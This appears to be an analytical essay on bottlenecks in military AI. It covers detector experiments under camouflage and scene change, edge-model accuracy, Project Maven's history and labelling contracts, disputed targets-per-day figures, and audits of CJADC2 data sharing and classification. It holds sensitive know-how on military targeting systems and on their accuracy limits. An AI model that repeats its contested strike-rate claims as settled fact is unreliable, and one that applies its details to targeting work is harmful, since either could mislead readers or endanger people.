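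Stein and colleagues tried a cheaper method against camouflage. They used Qwen, a general image-editing model, to add camouflage to their ordinary training photographs, then trained the detector on a mix in which a quarter of the pictures were edited. Its score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, which recovered 44 percent of the loss caused by camouflage without using any real pictures of it. Part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles, since drawing black bars across the photographs instead raised the score to 62.6.

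The edits failed on multi-spectral covers, which the team thinks are rare in the public images that Qwen learned from. The detector's score on those covers fell from 75.4 to 70.9. The team then adapted Qwen with 14 pairs of images, and the score rose to 76.5, or to 79.8 when more edited pictures were included. Results varied by several points between runs. Still, a good general model made a very small amount of specialised data more useful, so the experiment gives some support to the cases for both better models and better data.

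Radar researchers often test synthetic data on SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs real radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated ones, with 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing. Its creators used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to make the simulations match. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) warns that this is a very favourable case, because a vehicle in the field may differ a lot from the 3D model. Added armour, fuel drums or a different turret angle change a tank's radar echo. High scores on SAMPLE are therefore evidence about vehicles that an army already knows well.

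### Models that arrive pretrained

Pretraining on public images saves many labels. Fokkinga and colleagues reached 83.1 with 360 labelled photographs partly because their detector was pretrained on large general image collections. In a rough comparison from Shaya's experiments, a small network trained from scratch on the MSTAR images got 80.6 percent right, while a larger one pretrained on public photographs got 99.1 percent with the same labels. Some of that gain came from the network's size, and some from learning the backgrounds better.

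Pretraining on military-style images did not protect a model from changes of scene. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images. On the ordinary tests it matched a network pretrained on photographs, but it relied more on the background. In new scenes it recognised 16.8 percent of vehicles, compared with 22.8 percent for the photograph-trained network. ATRNet-STAR reports the opposite order, with 19.5 percent for SARATR-X and 16.5 percent for the other network, so the ranking depends on how the two are trained, and neither comes close to a useful level.

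Developers can also skip military labels entirely. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of public detectors on footage that none of the models could have seen before. A European Defence Fund project had recorded it in France and Norway, in rain and snow, with some vehicles partly hidden by trees. The detectors had to find people and vehicles but not name the type. The best of them, RT-DETR, scored 29.3 on the lenient measure. It did well on large, close objects, but no model passed 10 on the strict measure for small objects seen from the air.

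The team then trained the detectors further on VisDrone, a civilian set of labelled drone images from Chinese cities. One version of RT-DETR improved from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial footage but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on ground footage. Labels from a different country and for different kinds of vehicle still helped when the viewpoint matched. The authors conclude that training on military data is "still crucial". They showed that the alternatives fall short, but they never trained on their own military footage, so they did not measure how much military labels would add.

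Small objects matter because they are so common in overhead imagery. In *LEVIRDet* (2026), a public collection of overhead images with 159 categories of object, 62 percent of the labelled objects are less than 32 pixels across. A general-purpose design can handle some overhead tasks. The model in *GeBDA* (2026) generates written damage assessments from satellite images, and its building counts were almost perfectly correlated with the true counts. It performed poorly when the post-disaster images came from radar, because its image-processing component had been trained on ordinary colour pictures. *GeBDA* is a research model, so it is only indirect evidence about the commercial assistants that the Pentagon now buys.

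### Public stand-ins and fielded systems

Public datasets are good for discovering how models fail. Researchers can learn without secret footage that a network may be recognising the grass around a tank, and a military tester can check for the same fault by blanking out the vehicle. Comparisons between training methods probably also carry over to military data, at least as to which method does better.

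These scores don't carry over to military systems, and they could be too low or too high. They could be too low because military developers may have thousands of images from the right sensor, through labelling contracts like the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's, so their models could do far better than a detector trained on 360 web photographs. They could be too high because web photographs are mostly close-ups. Fokkinga and colleagues note that finding the vehicle in them was easy and that most of the gains came from naming it correctly, whereas a drone often has to find it first. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) draws the same distinction between sharp public photographs with the vehicle in the centre and frames from videos shot in Ukraine. Comparing scores from different papers is also risky. According to *SULAND v2* (2026), a dataset for spotting landmines from drones and ground robots,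 few studies in that field test a detector under changed conditions.

Some low scores make the problem look worse than it is. Liezenga and colleagues found that their detectors sometimes drew a box round a tank's hull and left out the gun barrel, which the labellers had included. Those boxes scored lower under the overlap rule, though knowing that a tank was there would still be useful to a soldier.

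The experiments also provide little evidence about cost, which is half of the marginal test. The 240 photographs that improved the TNO detector so much were already on the web. By contrast, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) reports that its dataset took nearly two years to build. The dataset came from a laboratory at China's National University of Defense Technology (*SAR-GTR*, 2025) and shows ordinary civilian vehicles, which the laboratory could park wherever it liked. Enemy vehicles in combat would cost more to record, and no public experiment estimates that cost.

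### The 30 percent gap on board drones

A drone's small computer limits accuracy whatever the quality of the labels. Steckler's figure, that the best detectors on such devices do roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, comes from a review of the popular YOLO family of detectors. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) compares the sizes in which each generation appears, from "nano" for small devices up to "large", on COCO, a public set of photographs of everyday things such as cars, people and clocks. In the YOLO26 generation, the nano version scores 39.8 on the strict measure and the large one about 53, so the nano score is 25 percent lower. In the newer YOLO27, the scores are 42.3 and 60.4, a difference of 30 percent.

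So the figure compares the smallest and largest versions of one product on everyday photographs from COCO, which has no category for tanks. The review reports no test on a flying drone. Calling the large version a "laboratory" model is also misleading, because it processes an image in 2.3 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. The next size up from nano in YOLO27 scores 49.6, only 18 percent below the largest, so a drone that can carry a slightly better chip recovers a good part of the gap.

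Steckler also says that detectors of this kind have generally stopped improving on the main benchmarks, and links to *YOLO Evolution* (2024), in which the YOLOv12 generation needed more computation without significant gains. The large YOLO27 has since beaten the large YOLO26 by about 7 points, so detectors are improving again on everyday photographs. Small detectors have improved too, with the nano version going from 34.3 in an updated YOLOv5 to 39.5 in YOLO11. Both learned from the same COCO images, so the gain came from better design. That gain did not carry over well to the French and Norwegian footage, where the best YOLO11 scored 24.5 and the best YOLOv5 23.6.

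A model designed for its task can make up for a small computer. *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) presents detectors built to run on the satellite itself and compares them with the winner of the xView2 challenge. On the same xBD images, the new model scored 58.2 on the lenient measure and the winner scored 38.8. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because the winner was designed to shade in damaged areas and its output had to be converted into boxes.

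The tests differ too much for an exact ranking, but a gap of 25 to 30 percent is a little smaller than the 34 percent loss camouflage caused in the TNO detector, and much smaller than the loss when Shaya's network moved to new scenes. Liezenga and colleagues found that bigger models also did better on military footage, but their best model scored below 30 even with no limit on computer size, so putting a better chip on the drone would have left most of the problem unsolved.

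## Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

Unlike the public experiments, Project Maven had real drone footage, analysts working in a war, and money to label the footage. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, founded it on 26 April 2017. The founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), required the new team to organise a labelling effort and build, buy or adapt algorithms; to work out how much computing power it needed and how to get it; and then to fit the results into existing military programmes in 90-day "sprints". The team's first job was to help analysts with video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS).

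Labelling comes first in the memo, together with algorithms, probably more because that work had to start first than because it was the hardest. Work thought the Pentagon had enough recordings but too few people to watch them. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single drone produced many terabytes a day, that a team working round the clock could get through only a fraction of that, and that most of the footage disappeared unwatched. Maven therefore began with plentiful collection, poor retention and hardly any labels.

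### The first labels and the first users

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, planned to start with 38 classes of object. He described preparing the data as "inherently governmental" work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Military analysts and engineers sorted and cleaned the footage. To deal with secrecy, a labelling company supplied services on three networks, some of them classified, so that government staff could label the footage there.

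By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. Spread evenly over 38 classes, that would be about 4,000 images per class, rising to about 26,000 at a million. The TNO experiment got respectable results from 24 photographs per type of vehicle, but those were mostly close-ups. Allen attributes the larger numbers to the variety of altitudes, angles, resolutions and crowded scenes in drone footage. If Maven's errors had followed the 0.3 exponent from the earlier example, going from 150,000 images to a million would have cut them by about 43 percent. The Pentagon has not published Maven's actual learning curve.

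The team was also short of compute. The Pentagon had spent billions of dollars moving its work to the cloud, but it had designed none of that infrastructure for training AI, so Maven built its own clusters of graphics processors. Even so, the first models reached analysts in early December, a little over six months after the money arrived, and the whole effort cost about $70 million. Money and a determined team overcame the first shortage of labels in months. Allen gives most of the credit to the way the team worked. It was small, brought in outside experts, and ran labelling, computing, model-building and user feedback at the same time.

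Allen, writing within weeks of the first deployment, called its success "frankly incredible", but users' later experience was worse. Cukor insisted on trying barely tested models in real wars because he thought only use would improve them, according to Manson in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from a 2026 book on the programme. Somalia was one of the first places, because a member of the team knew the commander there and a failure would attract little attention. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the models fitted badly with the older systems at the base. They examined each frame of video separately, so the boxes they drew flickered on and off, and they marked everything. The analysts soon stopped using them.

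A detector can find a truck in most frames and still flicker like that. Suppose it finds the truck in 60 percent of frames, and each miss is independent of the last. At thirty frames a second, the box would appear or vanish about 14 times every second. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the true figure would be lower, but an analyst would still find the box hard to watch. More labels would reduce the misses. Software that links detections from one frame to the next would also steady the box, without new labels.

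Maven sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside the analysts. They adjusted the display, deciding such details as whether to mark a person with an outline or with a blob that might hide a weapon on their shoulder. Eventually a model spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, and some doubters changed their minds. Manson says the tools stayed "extremely shonky" for years after that.

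This fits neither of the predictions that Maven was supposed to distinguish between. Progress stalled after the labels arrived, not before. The armed services resisted the tools, whereas adoption-capacity theory predicts that they would spread easily. Maven went to Somalia partly because it was making so little headway with the services. The theory explains this resistance better if Maven threatened intelligence staff's control of information. Cukor wanted to deliver AI directly to the people running operations, bypassing the intelligence organisations.

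### From Google to Palantir

Google's cloud division was an early supplier of recognition models and a map to show their results. In 2018 Google employees protested the company's involvement in what they called the business of war, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Cukor then approached Palantir, a data-analysis company he had known since about 2009. Palantir at first resisted making only a user interface, because it wanted to do the data analysis as well. After competing with other companies in a six-month pilot, it built what became the Maven Smart System, which puts information from many sources on one map and lets the user click on a point to get its coordinates.

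Work on models continued after the project lost Google, a leading AI company. Between September 2018 and February 2020, the project signed three contracts with ECS Federal, one with MORSE Corporation, and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) lists these agreements and reports that developers produced an improved algorithm about every six months. This is weak evidence for the strong data claim that good models were replaceable, because nobody can tell how much better the models would have been if Google had stayed.

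The inspector general found that the contracts were well monitored but that the monitoring methods had not been written down. An official who oversaw the contracts said Maven's staff had to spend a lot of time on supervision because few people in the Pentagon understood how AI development works. Skilled people were therefore scarce too, which fits Ding and Dafoe's theory better than any theory about data.

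The best evidence from Maven that data is the bottleneck comes from Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The US European Command and the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, set up a cell to find Russian targets and pass information to Ukraine. Maven's models were not adapted to snow, tanks or Ukraine. The staff gathered more satellite images and asked Microsoft and Amazon to retrain the models overnight, and the models began to find vehicles in the long Russian column heading for Kyiv (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). Because the organisation and mission stayed the same while new data arrived, the episode comes fairly close to isolating the effect of additional data, although engineers at two of the world's largest software companies were also working on the models.

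Manson told Hendrix that object recognition still wasn't good enough in Ukraine, but that officials could argue inside the Pentagon that the Maven Smart System was very helpful. Analysts in Somalia had switched off recognition models that they had no good way to use, while those in Ukraine kept a useful map despite its mediocre recognition. These are two anecdotes, and the technology had improved in between, but they suggest that users valued connected data more than object recognition.

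A later effort fell short despite having plenty of data. The Pentagon wanted to put Maven's models on drones that could find ships by themselves, and fed the models a huge amount of imagery of Chinese vessels. The models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but according to Manson the project partly "fell flat" because they were hard to fit to many kinds of drone and arrived late, offices fought one another, and some drone makers preferred their own software.

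Much of this history comes from Manson. Lawfare (2026), reviewing the book, found it hard to understand how one reporter had learned so much about the project. The accounts rely heavily on people who worked on Maven, many of whose reputations depend on how it turned out.

### The move to NGA and the growth of the software

In 2022 the Pentagon divided Maven in two. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over the imagery work, including the recognition models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. In November 2023 NGA's part became a programme of record, a formal programme with its own budget line. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the same status for the Maven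 Smart System in March 2026 and moved its oversight entirely to the CDAO.

The software spread quickly once it had official backing. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, over four times as many as in March 2024. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 in spring 2026, but extrapolated that figure from a growth rate claimed by Palantir. By 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding the software data from 179 sources. NATO began using a version in 2025. Besides drawing boxes around objects, the system now suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike a target and compares the options by distance, time and fuel.

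MeriTalk (2025) reports that the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract by $795 million, to $1.3 billion through 2029. For the 2027 budget year alone, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related system for planning strikes. These sums cover much more than data integration, and actual spending may fall below the contract ceiling. Software that connects databases is itself data infrastructure, so someone who believes data is the bottleneck can count Palantir's success as support, even though it provides little evidence about a shortage of labels.

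### The Sequoia labelling contract

NGA's demand for labels also grew. On 30 September 2024 the agency asked companies to bid for Sequoia, its largest labelling effort to date. NGA (2024) describes a single-company contract with a ceiling of $708 million and up to seven years to place orders. Spending the full amount over seven years would average about $100 million a year, more than the $70 million that Allen gave as the cost of Maven's whole first phase. Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country’s largest data-labeling effort* compares the contract with an estimated $800 million spent on labelling worldwide in a single year, two years earlier.

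Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020, won the contract. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* reports that its partners include the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, Whiteboard Federal, and the satellite company Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence. So contractors now do on a large scale the work that Cukor had called inherently governmental.

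Most of the labels are for imagery and are used to train Maven's models to detect, distinguish and track objects. NGA can also order labels for text-processing software and office automation tools. The contract serves NGA's own programmes, other agencies that work with imagery, and the rest of the Pentagon. NGA's announcement does not give the material's classification level, but Enabled Intelligence specialises in labelling for classified systems, and NGA posted the full request for bids on a classified website. That restricts the work to people with clearances, which probably makes each label more expensive.

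Frank Whitworth, the admiral who then ran NGA, justified the spending on data labeling by the need to tell combatants from civilians, which he called one of the hardest things in targeting (Breaking Defense, *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push*). He was therefore arguing for labels on grounds of accuracy, while most of Maven's published results concern speed.

The labelling bill rose after seven years of labelling, when it should have fallen if labels were a one-off hurdle. The rise fits the view that data is specific to each application, since every new sensor, region and type of vehicle needs its own examples. However, NGA may simply be doing more. *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) describes a field kit called GAMBLER, with which soldiers can train a model for a particular need in hours or days instead of months.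 Cheaper models can increase the total demand for labels even as each model needs fewer of them.

### How many targets a day

The most quoted figures on Maven's effect come from an unnamed NGA official. The official told Manson that computer vision had taken the United States from being able to hit fewer than 100 targets a day to being able to hit 1,000. Large language models, which in Maven's case meant Anthropic's Claude, then raised the number to 5,000. (Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over the terms of its use.)

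The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a different cause for a similar gain. According to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), Central Command said the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours had risen tenfold, and credited data-sharing and processing tools that the CDAO had tried out in an experiment. GAO also reports that a team from the XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation, and that officials there believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000.

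| Source of the figure | What it counts | Before | After | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA official, in Manson | Targets the US is able to hit in a day | Under 100 | 1,000, then 5,000 | Computer vision, then language models |
| Central Command, in GAO | Targets it can identify and act on in 24 hours | Not given | Ten times as many | Data sharing and processing |
| XVIII Airborne Corps, in GAO | Targets a team processed in a day | 55 | 5,000 hoped for | Advanced AI tools |
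| CSIS | Targets struck on the first day of the 2026 Iran war | A tenth as many "possible" | More than 1,000 | Maven Smart System |

The tenfold gains are probably the same gain. If they were separate, they would multiply, and a force that started at 55 targets a day would reach 550 with computer vision and 5,500 once it added data sharing, before it used any language model. The NGA official puts that stage at only 1,000. Central Command was also an early and heavy user of Maven. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reports that General Kurilla brought a data-centred way of working, including parts of Maven, when he took over the command. GAO does not say that the experiment used Maven's tools, so it isn't certain that the gains are the same.

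Institutional interest may partly explain why NGA and Central Command credited different improvements. NGA builds the computer-vision models, and its official credited computer vision. Central Command was describing a data-sharing experiment to auditors who were examining data sharing. Settling the question would require knowing what happened when a unit received one improvement without the other, and no public source reports this.

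In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, Cukor said that before these tools, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. On those numbers, nearly all of a tenfold gain would have to come from faster gathering, which favours data integration as the explanation. But the numbers sound rhetorical, and as the programme's first chief Cukor is not a neutral witness. A model that finds the trucks in an hour of video also does some of the gathering, so the effects of data integration and of the models are hard to separate.

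The 5,000 figure is more doubtful than the 1,000 figure. GAO's April 2025 report described 5,000 as a goal officers hoped to reach, while Manson's book, a year later, described it as something the United States could already do. The official may have had new test results, or people may have begun repeating the earlier hope as fact. CSIS also reports the fivefold gain, but cites the same anonymous official.

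The popular comparison between 20 people and 2,000 calls for the same caution. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET case study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven, reports that about 20 people in the corps's exercises matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Whitworth and CSIS both repeated this result, so the three sources amount to one finding. An exercise is also easier than a war, and the newer cell benefited from two decades of ordinary progress in computers and communications.

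### Speed, accuracy and effect in Iran

The 2026 war in Iran was the first chance to compare these claimed rates with a large campaign. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 6,000 in the first ten days, or about 600 a day. By early April the total had passed 12,000. These daily rates are far below 5,000. A force may not use all its capacity because it can run out of worthwhile targets, aircraft or bombs. These shortages then replace the software as the bottleneck, and faster targeting no longer adds strikes.

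The first day is also a poor measure of how fast Maven finds targets, because planners choose many of a campaign's opening targets in advance. The NPR programme Fresh Air, introducing an interview with Manson, described the first day's strikes as nearly double the scale of the opening "shock and awe" campaign against Iraq in 2003. That would mean US forces could hit several hundred targets in a day long before Maven existed. If so, the official's "under 100" cannot be the whole US military's capacity for prepared strikes. It makes more sense as a count of targets that staff found and approved during the fighting, but the official did not define the figure. Manson told Hendrix that the high number of strikes in Iran "doesn't have to be because of AI".

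Central Command says that AI shortened some of its processes from days or hours to seconds. Manson reports that the tools were Maven's, with Claude speeding up decisions and computer vision finding objects. Whitworth said in May 2025 that one unit in an exercise had cut the time between detecting a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. He added that the models' delay in processing images had improved by 80 percent in a year. He spoke at length about the importance of telling combatants from civilians but gave no figure for how often the models were right.

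The only error rates in wide circulation come from press accounts of tests with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and did worse outside the desert scenes that dominated its training data. The accounts leave out how often it reported objects that weren't there, which matters just as much when the output is a list of targets. The tests predate the current models, so they may understate current accuracy. The drop in accuracy outside the desert is more informative than the 60 percent figure, because Shaya's radar network also lost accuracy in new scenes, and more varied labels might well reduce the drop.

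The inspector general's 2022 report on Maven covers contract management and gives no accuracy results, and an earlier evaluation, from 2019, remains secret. NGA has started to accredit models against common standards and had approved two by May 2025, one of them Maven's. That process examines how developers build and test a model, and NGA has not published the scores.

Human checking could make a detector with 60 percent accuracy useful, since analysts can reject false detections. But checking takes time, which reduces the gain in speed. At 1,000 targets a day, one team working round the clock would have 86 seconds for each target, and fifty teams would have 72 minutes. The public figures for Iran don't include the number of reviewers or the time spent per target, so they can't show whether checking kept pace. A US Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school on the first day of the war. A single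 strike can't establish an error rate, and this one counts against Maven only if Maven helped choose the target.

Hitting more targets does not necessarily win a war, either. In their conversation about Iran, Bateman recalled that the Pentagon had been seduced by body counts before, and Manson replied that faster strikes leave open questions such as whether the enemy has the will to keep fighting. A former member of the US special operations command told Manson of the wars before Maven, "We were really good at killing people, but it didn't get us very far."

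## Joint command and control: audits of data sharing and classification

Central Command credited its faster targeting largely to shared data, and the Pentagon has spent years trying to give all its forces the same advantage through an effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). Command and control is the work of directing forces, from finding out what is happening to sending orders. In many American operations centres, data arrives from separate systems on separate screens, and analysts retype it into another system, which the Pentagon calls the "swivel chair" approach. CJADC2 aims to connect those systems. According to GAO, the Pentagon's strategy warns that its organisations can't use AI effectively to sort through this data while it stays in separate places.

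### Why "every sensor to every shooter" fell out of favour

When the effort began in 2019, officials summed it up as connecting "every sensor to every shooter". Any satellite, radar or drone that found a target could pass it to any ship, aircraft or gun that could hit it. In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined", its word for operations with allies, to the effort's name. *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* (Demarest, 2023) quotes Margie Palmieri, a CDAO deputy, as saying the Pentagon wanted to signal that it always fights alongside allies.

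A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see the slogan as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO doesn't give the official's reasons, but one may be the number of links required. Full command of a battle requires links between hundreds of critical systems. If 300 systems each needed a custom link to every other, engineers would have to build and maintain 44,850 links. A common data format would cut the job to 300 converters, but the owner of every system would have to adopt it. Many of the links would also be useless, since a submarine has little use for data from an artillery radar far inland.

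In October 2024 the team that coordinates CJADC2 listed twelve functions that its systems should perform, in four groups: understanding the situation, planning, directing forces and operating with allies. One function is to track a target continuously. These functions are easier to test than the general idea of CJADC2. But the team also says in its briefings that CJADC2 has no single end point, and CDAO's *CJADC2* page describes it as "not a single system", so officials have no fixed goal against which to measure how much of the work is finished.

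### What GAO's auditors found

GAO conducted its audit from December 2022 to April 2025. Its staff met officials from the Joint Staff, the CDAO, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and the XVIII Airborne Corps. They also met officials from all eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, seven of them by region, and read planning documents, some of them secret. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 for fiscal year 2025.

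GAO found no framework to guide that spending or to track progress. The coordinating team had issued a strategy, an implementation plan, technical designs and campaign plans, but officials in the Air Force and some commands said these had not changed how they thought about command and control. Several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. Officials at Indo-Pacific Command and elsewhere wanted to know which of many approaches to the same problem to prioritize.

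Meanwhile, the effort to connect military systems was also adding new separate ones. Central Command and European Command each ran their own system for sharing data with partners, and the Air Force, Army and Navy each had their own integration programme. The Pentagon partly accepted GAO's recommendation to create a framework, and replied that its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would serve that purpose once it matured.

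GAO groups the obstacles under acquisition, policy and organisation. Sorting them instead by what stops the data, and noting who could remove each one, shows that a data office can fix few of them alone.

| Barrier | Kind | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and satellites built to one service's requirements, often with a contractor's private designs | Technical | The services and their contractors |
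| Proprietary software interfaces | Technical | Contractors, or the CDAO through its contracts |
| Secrecy levels and limits on foreign access | Legal | Senior Pentagon or government leaders |
| Allies with no data-sharing agreements among themselves | Legal | The allies |
| Intelligence agencies' own data standards and security rules | Organisational, partly legal | The agencies and the Pentagon together |
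| Services that fund their own programmes before joint ones | Organisational | Pentagon leaders, through budgets |

The technical barriers often resulted from purchasing decisions. An application programming interface (API) is a standard way for one program to get data from another. If a contractor uses a proprietary one, the government may struggle to connect other software to it. In an earlier report, GAO found that several weapons programmes had made too little use of open designs, partly because the Pentagon gave them too little incentive. CDAO officials told GAO they were having success getting CJADC2 vendors to improve their APIs.

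GAO did not time any data transfers, so its list of barriers doesn't show how much delay each one causes. Commands and services said that moving data between secrecy levels caused some of the largest delays, which is the closest the report comes to a ranking. The people GAO describes meeting were mostly in organisations that want more data. It also reports the views of the intelligence agencies, but names none of them among the organisations it met.

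### How secrecy keeps data on its own network

If an American patrol aircraft photographs a hostile ship and an Australian frigate nearby needs the picture, someone first has to decide how to classify it. Data about the position of forces tends to get a high classification because it is current and may reveal how the United States obtained it. If the photograph is classified secret, it goes onto a network for secret data.

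The photograph may also carry a tag that limits which countries can receive it. "Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals", or NOFORN, bars release to anyone who isn't American, while other tags allow release to named countries. According to GAO, such tags are hard to change, even if they are too strict or officials decide that sharing would serve US interests.

Data must also pass through a controlled gateway to move between networks in different security zones, and someone must have the authority to send it. The Army, Navy and Air Force can set the classification of data, but that authority does not let them arrange its transfer between levels. An Air Force officer could therefore decide correctly that a photograph should be shared with Australia and still be unable to send it.

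Finally, the frigate has to be on a network that the United States shares with Australia. If a Japanese ship is in the same group, Australia and Japan also need an agreement with each other before they can join the same data-sharing environment. With ten partners, the United States would need ten agreements, and the partners would need another 45 among themselves. Multilateral agreements can cover many pairs at once, but the United States can't sign them on other countries' behalf.

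GAO describes a database that is critical to cooperation between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is classified secret and tagged NOFORN, so Australia and the United Kingdom can't open it. GAO does not report what the database contains or why it has the tag. Perhaps someone applied the tag out of habit, or perhaps a few records came from a source that the United States shares with nobody. If those were 1 percent of the records, tagging the whole database would also keep the two partners from seeing the other 99 percent.

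Correctly tagged information can still need further approval before it is shared with allies. For a July 2025 report on space operations, GAO interviewed American officials and officials from six partner nations. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, GAO found that intelligence agencies sometimes required extra approval before US Space Command could send information to allied space centres, even when it was already marked as releasable to those countries. That information needed no further collection, storage or tagging. "Sometimes" could mean weekly or twice a year, and the public report omits details from a classified version.

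In December 2023 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, signed a new classification policy for space programmes. It dealt partly with the overuse of special access programmes, which restrict information more tightly than its secrecy level alone. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates decades-old classification policy for space programs* (2024) reports that the Pentagon hoped to work more easily with allies and industry. About eighteen months later GAO was still reporting over-classification, a problem the Pentagon had "grappled" with for years, according to Defense Daily's *Classification Remains Barrier to DoD Space Information Sharing with Allies*. A deputy secretary can change the Pentagon's own rules, but the intelligence agencies' approvals are a separate step.

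GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) found that decisions about what foreigners may see also involve several bodies with different authorities. Officials estimated that checking whether an existing policy or precedent covers a request takes from a few days to a year, though they said delays at that stage affect fewer than 10 percent of requests. By May 2026 the Pentagon had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms and expected to finish the rest by November. GAO concentrated on arms sales, so those figures are only a rough guide to how quickly a commander can share a photograph.

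### One network for each partner

The Pentagon's inspector general examined information sharing with allies, one of five parts of the CJADC2 plan, in *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025). Between July 2024 and May 2025, evaluators interviewed staff at three combatant commands and watched a demonstration with coalition forces. They found progress, but the Pentagon was still sharing classified information through many separate bilateral networks. The strategy's goal is for every approved partner to see and act on data from every other partner's command systems.

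Separate networks become unworkable as the number of partners grows. Five partners can form 31 groups, from one country alone to all five together, and giving each group its own network would require 31 networks. The alternative is data-centric security, in which each file carries tags stating who may open it and the system checks every request against those tags. One network could then serve all 31 groups. The Air Force is building such a network, the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE), for chat, email, files, voice and video with partners.

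These tags control access to data and are unrelated to the labels used to train models. They work only if everyone uses them the same way, because a system can't enforce a tag it doesn't recognise. DoD OIG found that neither the CDAO nor the Pentagon's chief information officer had set a standard for tagging data on partner networks. The Pentagon also lacked a standard way to judge the security risk of such networks until a committee approved one in March 2025. The Air Force had not defined what a finished version of SABRE, or even a minimum useful one, would have to do.

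The evaluators concluded that technology was outpacing policy. They wrote in one passage that the plan's approach to sharing "may not comply" with existing rules, and in another that it does not. The published version redacts much of the surrounding explanation, so outsiders can't tell how serious the conflict is. Officials agreed to write the tagging standard and, by August 2025, to define SABRE's minimum version. The inspector general left both recommendations open until it could verify the work.

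### The experiments and the missing common layer

The CDAO connects systems mainly through a series of trials called the Global Information Dominance Experiments, or GIDE, which it relaunched with the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Dietlin, 2023, *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments*). The trials run about every three months, use live data on operational networks, and pass useful tools on to the commands. Some focus on cooperation between commands, others on finding and striking targets or sharing data with allies. In February 2024 Hicks announced a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2 that had grown out of the experiments (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*).

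According to GAO, Central Command's planners used to collect a proposed operation from one set of staff and the supply figures from another, then combine them in documents and slides to see whether the plan was feasible. After the CDAO joined two large data systems, planners could see supply problems and adjust the plan immediately. Some other commands have adopted the tool. Existing data became more useful, and GAO mentions no new permission or better model behind the change. However, the account comes from officials with a stake in the experiments, and CDAO staff could choose problems they had a good chance of solving in three months.

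The XVIII Airborne Corps, which runs a similar series called Scarlet Dragon, reported making 62 software updates during ten months of a deployment. Its officials told GAO that other units would struggle to copy the approach because nobody had written formal guidelines for it. MeriTalk reports that in 2025 the CDAO added smaller experiments, called GIDE X, to address integration problems that keep operators from using the new tools fully.

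The CDAO's original plan, which it was pursuing in 2023, was a more ambitious one to connect the Pentagon's data sources through a single system. The sixth experiment, that June and July, aimed for a unified data layer that did not depend on any one vendor, according to MeriTalk. After a change of leadership, CDAO officials began to describe the layer as a computing environment that links data where it is already stored, and they told GAO that the Pentagon would have no single repository or integration layer. In May 2024 the office began Open DAGIR to license applications from many companies and run them on shared infrastructure. It held its first industry day for the experiments that July (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to expand industry pool for CJADC2 experimentation*).

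Officials from several organisations still feared vendor lock, in which switching suppliers costs so much that a customer can't leave. They had watched the CDAO rely on one contractor's AI software during the experiments. GAO does not name the contractor, but Palantir is the most likely candidate.

### Since the audits

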